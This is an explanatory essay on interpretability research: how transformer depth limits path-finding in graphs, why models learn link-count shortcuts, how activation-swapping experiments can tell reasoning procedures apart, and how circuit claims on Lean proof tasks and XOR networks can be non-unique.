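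Ye and colleagues analyse a simplified transformer in which each layer multiplies three copies of its input together. One layer can therefore compute *A*³, two layers can compute *A*⁹, and *L* layers can connect vertices up to 3^*L* links apart. They prove that this limit is exact if the model's weights are not negative. In their experiments, an ordinary two-layer transformer had the same nine-link limit.

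In a random graph, two vertices with many links each are probably connected, so a model can guess whether a path exists by adding up their links instead of tracing paths. This shortcut fails on a graph made of two separate groups in which every vertex is linked to all the others in its group, because two vertices from different groups have many links but no path between them.

Suppose a two-layer model is trained on a pair of vertices that are ten links apart. It can't find a path that long, but training penalises it for answering "not connected". It can reduce the penalty only by raising its score for well-linked vertices in general, which strengthens the shortcut. When every connected pair is close enough for the model to find the path, the path-finding part of the model can produce all the positive answers. The shortcut then mostly causes errors on disconnected graphs, so training removes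 it.

An experiment with ordinary two-layer transformers supports this explanation. After training on random graphs with 20 vertices, the models completely solved almost all new graphs of the same kind, but almost none that consisted of two separate chains of ten vertices. The longest path in such a chain has nine links, which is within the models' limit. When Ye and colleagues removed all graphs with longer paths from the training data, the model learned to solve the chains.

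Leaving out the graphs right at the limit made a one-layer model worse at longer chains, but including a small share of graphs beyond the limit did no noticeable harm.

The number of links is a cue in both training sets, because vertices with more links are more likely to be connected in random graphs of either kind. So a model can ignore a cue if it can learn something better, and a smaller model may learn the shortcut from the same dataset that a larger model learns the algorithm from. The model that Brinkmann and colleagues studied fits this pattern, since its one-step lookahead helped mainly on paths too long for its climb.

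A designer should therefore match the depth of the training problems to the model. This is difficult because the limit depends on the procedure. With six layers, climbing covers five links, merging covers about 32, and the simplified transformer of Ye and colleagues covers 729. Easy problems don't guarantee success either. In experiments by Saparov and colleagues, eight-layer models became less likely to learn the balanced problems as the graphs grew. On graphs with 31 vertices, larger models did not find the solution more reliably than smaller ones.

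### An intervention that separates climbing from merging

Two correct procedures can compute different intermediate values even if they always give the same answers. In the graph with two branches, merging stores at F that I is reachable, whereas pure climbing never computes this. A probe could look for that value at F, but finding it wouldn't prove that the model uses it to reach its answer. For example, the model of Brinkmann and colleagues also starts climbs from vertices unrelated to the goal, and it doesn't need those climbs for short paths.

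An intervention can test which values the model uses. It requires a twin of the problem in which the ends of the last two links are swapped.

- Original: D → E and H → I. The answer is B.
- Twin: D → I and H → E. The answer is F.

All other links stay the same, the two prompts have the same length, and each vertex appears equally often in both. We run the model on both prompts, then rerun it on the original, replacing some of its activations with those from the twin.

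| Activations taken from the twin | Climbing predicts | Merging predicts |
|---|---|---|
| The list of links, after layer 1 | F | F |
| The list of links, after layer 2 | B | F |
| The end of the prompt, after layer 2 | F | B |

After layer one, neither procedure has connected the goal to anything. Replacing the list of links at that point gives both of them the twin's graph, so both should answer F. This checks that the replacement works at all.

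After layer two, climbing has gone from E to D and stored the result at the end of the prompt. It still needs the links into D, C and B, but these are the same in both graphs, so it continues to B. Merging has stored only the start and the goal there. Its information about the graph is in the list of links, which now comes from the twin. In the twin, D leads to I and H leads to E, so merging finds that F leads to the goal.

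Replacing only the end of the prompt reverses the predictions. A model that climbs now continues from H, E's parent in the twin, and reaches F. A model that merges still uses the original list of links and answers B.

Li and colleagues' formula can measure how far the model's preference moves from B to F. A partial shift would suggest that the model uses both procedures or something else.

These predictions assume that merging works forwards from the start. A model could also merge backwards from the goal and keep the result at the end of the prompt. It would then respond to these replacements in the same way as a climbing model. Longer paths can distinguish backward merging from climbing, because climbing uses the fifth link from the goal only in layer six, while backward merging has included it by layer four. Replacing the list of links after layer four with a twin that differs in that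 fifth link should therefore affect only the climbing model.

A more general worry is that each replacement combines parts of two runs in a way the model never encounters in normal use. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) describes a debate about interventions that may activate pathways that are dormant in ordinary runs. Testing predictions in both directions, as in the table, makes it less likely that results produced by such pathways would match one procedure throughout.

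### Circuits on controlled Lean proofs

Interventions can also mislead when researchers use them to extract a circuit, a small part of a model that is enough to produce a behaviour. *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (Sheng and Fu, 2026) studies this on problems in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. The model receives a goal and some statements with their proofs, and has to write the next command. For example, to prove "(p and q) or r" from proofs of p and q, it has to choose the left side of the "or" and combine the two proofs.

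The generator has four tasks that use a single rule and five that combine rules. It randomises the names and adds unused statements, so a model can't memorise fixed strings. The best-trained models averaged 95.8% on new problems from this generator, but their accuracy fell sharply when Sheng and Fu changed the presentation or the depth.

| Change to the problems | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 95.79% |
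| Different distractors | 0.51% |
| Different labels | 1.30% |
| Goal stated first | 2.92% |
| Deeper combinations of rules | 0.42% |

The models evidently still depended on the format, even though the names had been randomised. The scores may understate what the models had learned about proofs, because a single wrong token makes a whole command count as wrong, and a model that fails to find the goal in an unfamiliar layout can't apply its rules. But a model that had learned to ignore irrelevant statements should have coped with different distractors.

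For each combined task, Sheng and Fu switched off everything except the circuits for the single-rule tasks it was made from. In the version of the model without forced zero weights, the smallest type of circuit they extracted preserved 93% of the correct predictions. Circuits for the wrong single-rule tasks preserved 77%, compared with 30% for random parts of the same size. So the circuits contain something specific to each rule, but much of what they do seems to be common to all the tasks, probably including handling the shared format.

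Sheng and Fu also asked whether two models used the same attention heads. They compared the ten highest-scoring heads in an ordinary model with the ten highest-scoring heads in a model whose training had forced 75% of the weights to zero. The overlap, measured as the number of shared heads divided by the number of heads in either set, was 0.666. However, many heads had tied scores, and the program broke ties in numerical order. This alone makes two models look similar, because it picks the same low-numbered heads in both. With ties broken at random, the overlap fell to 0.028.

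Some conclusions did not depend on the method. Models with different earlier training ranked in the same order by circuit size across repeated extractions and two ways of representing attention heads. The researchers also switched off the parts that a combined task used but its single-rule tasks did not. In the model with 75% zero weights, accuracy on the combined tasks fell from at least 97.5% to between 29.5% and 94%, depending on the task, while accuracy on the single-rule tasks stayed above 99%. This is better evidence of a separate mechanism for combining rules than any overlap score, because the experiment tested a prediction about behaviour that could have failed.

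### Can several explanations pass the same test?

Even a perfect result from interventions may not single out one procedure. Méloux and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR. Many different procedures compute XOR. For example, "(x or y) but not both" uses the intermediate value "x or y", while "(x and not y) or (y and not x)" uses "x and not y".

Méloux and colleagues used interchange intervention accuracy to compare a candidate procedure with the network. The researcher picks an intermediate value in the procedure and the neurons that supposedly represent it, and replaces both with their values from another input. The score is the share of these replacements after which the procedure and the network give the same output. Both procedures they tried achieved a perfect score. Across the two, they found 159 different ways of matching intermediate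 values to neurons.

They also found 85 parts of the network that each computed XOR perfectly on its own, and each part had an average of about 536 consistent interpretations as logic gates. Making the network larger increased the number of explanations, while training it on several functions at once reduced it.

This is a serious problem for anyone who searches a network until some procedure fits, but it is less serious for the two-branch test. XOR has only four possible inputs, so few cases can rule out a wrong explanation, whereas a graph generator can supply thousands of different twins. Méloux and colleagues also searched every set of neurons for a match. The graph test instead fixes in advance which positions and layers to replace, and the two procedures would give different answers after the replacement, so they can't both pass.

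Different circuits can carry out the same procedure. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits from five language models with up to 1.4 billion parameters. The models had to continue a sequence that had appeared earlier in the text, and the researchers varied only how common its tokens were. The circuits looked different for rare and common tokens, but circuits found on one kind worked about as well on the other. In all but the smallest model, the connections found in most circuits were enough to reach at least 99% of the circuits' performance.

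To check that their tests could detect a real difference, Bayat Makou and colleagues trained small models to copy from the prompt when given one cue and to answer from memory when given another. The circuits for the two rules differed both in structure and in what they could do. So a researcher who finds two different circuits should test each one on the problems used to find the other before concluding that the model reasons in two ways.

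Other studies have found less agreement. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varied the choices that go into an analysis and found circuits that were not functionally interchangeable. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested groups of neurons in pretrained language models and found that alternative groups were common when a model was unsure of its answer and less common when it was confident. This is a reason for studies of reasoning trees to report results separately for problems that the model solves with confidence.

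A yes-or-no answer to whether a model uses a procedure may also be too coarse. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) points out that the usual formal standard, causal abstraction, is all-or-nothing, which makes it hard to describe an explanation that covers only part of a model's behaviour. For example, the model of Brinkmann and colleagues climbs the tree for paths of up to five links and combines several mechanisms for longer ones. A researcher can instead report the depths at which the model passes the test for climbing.
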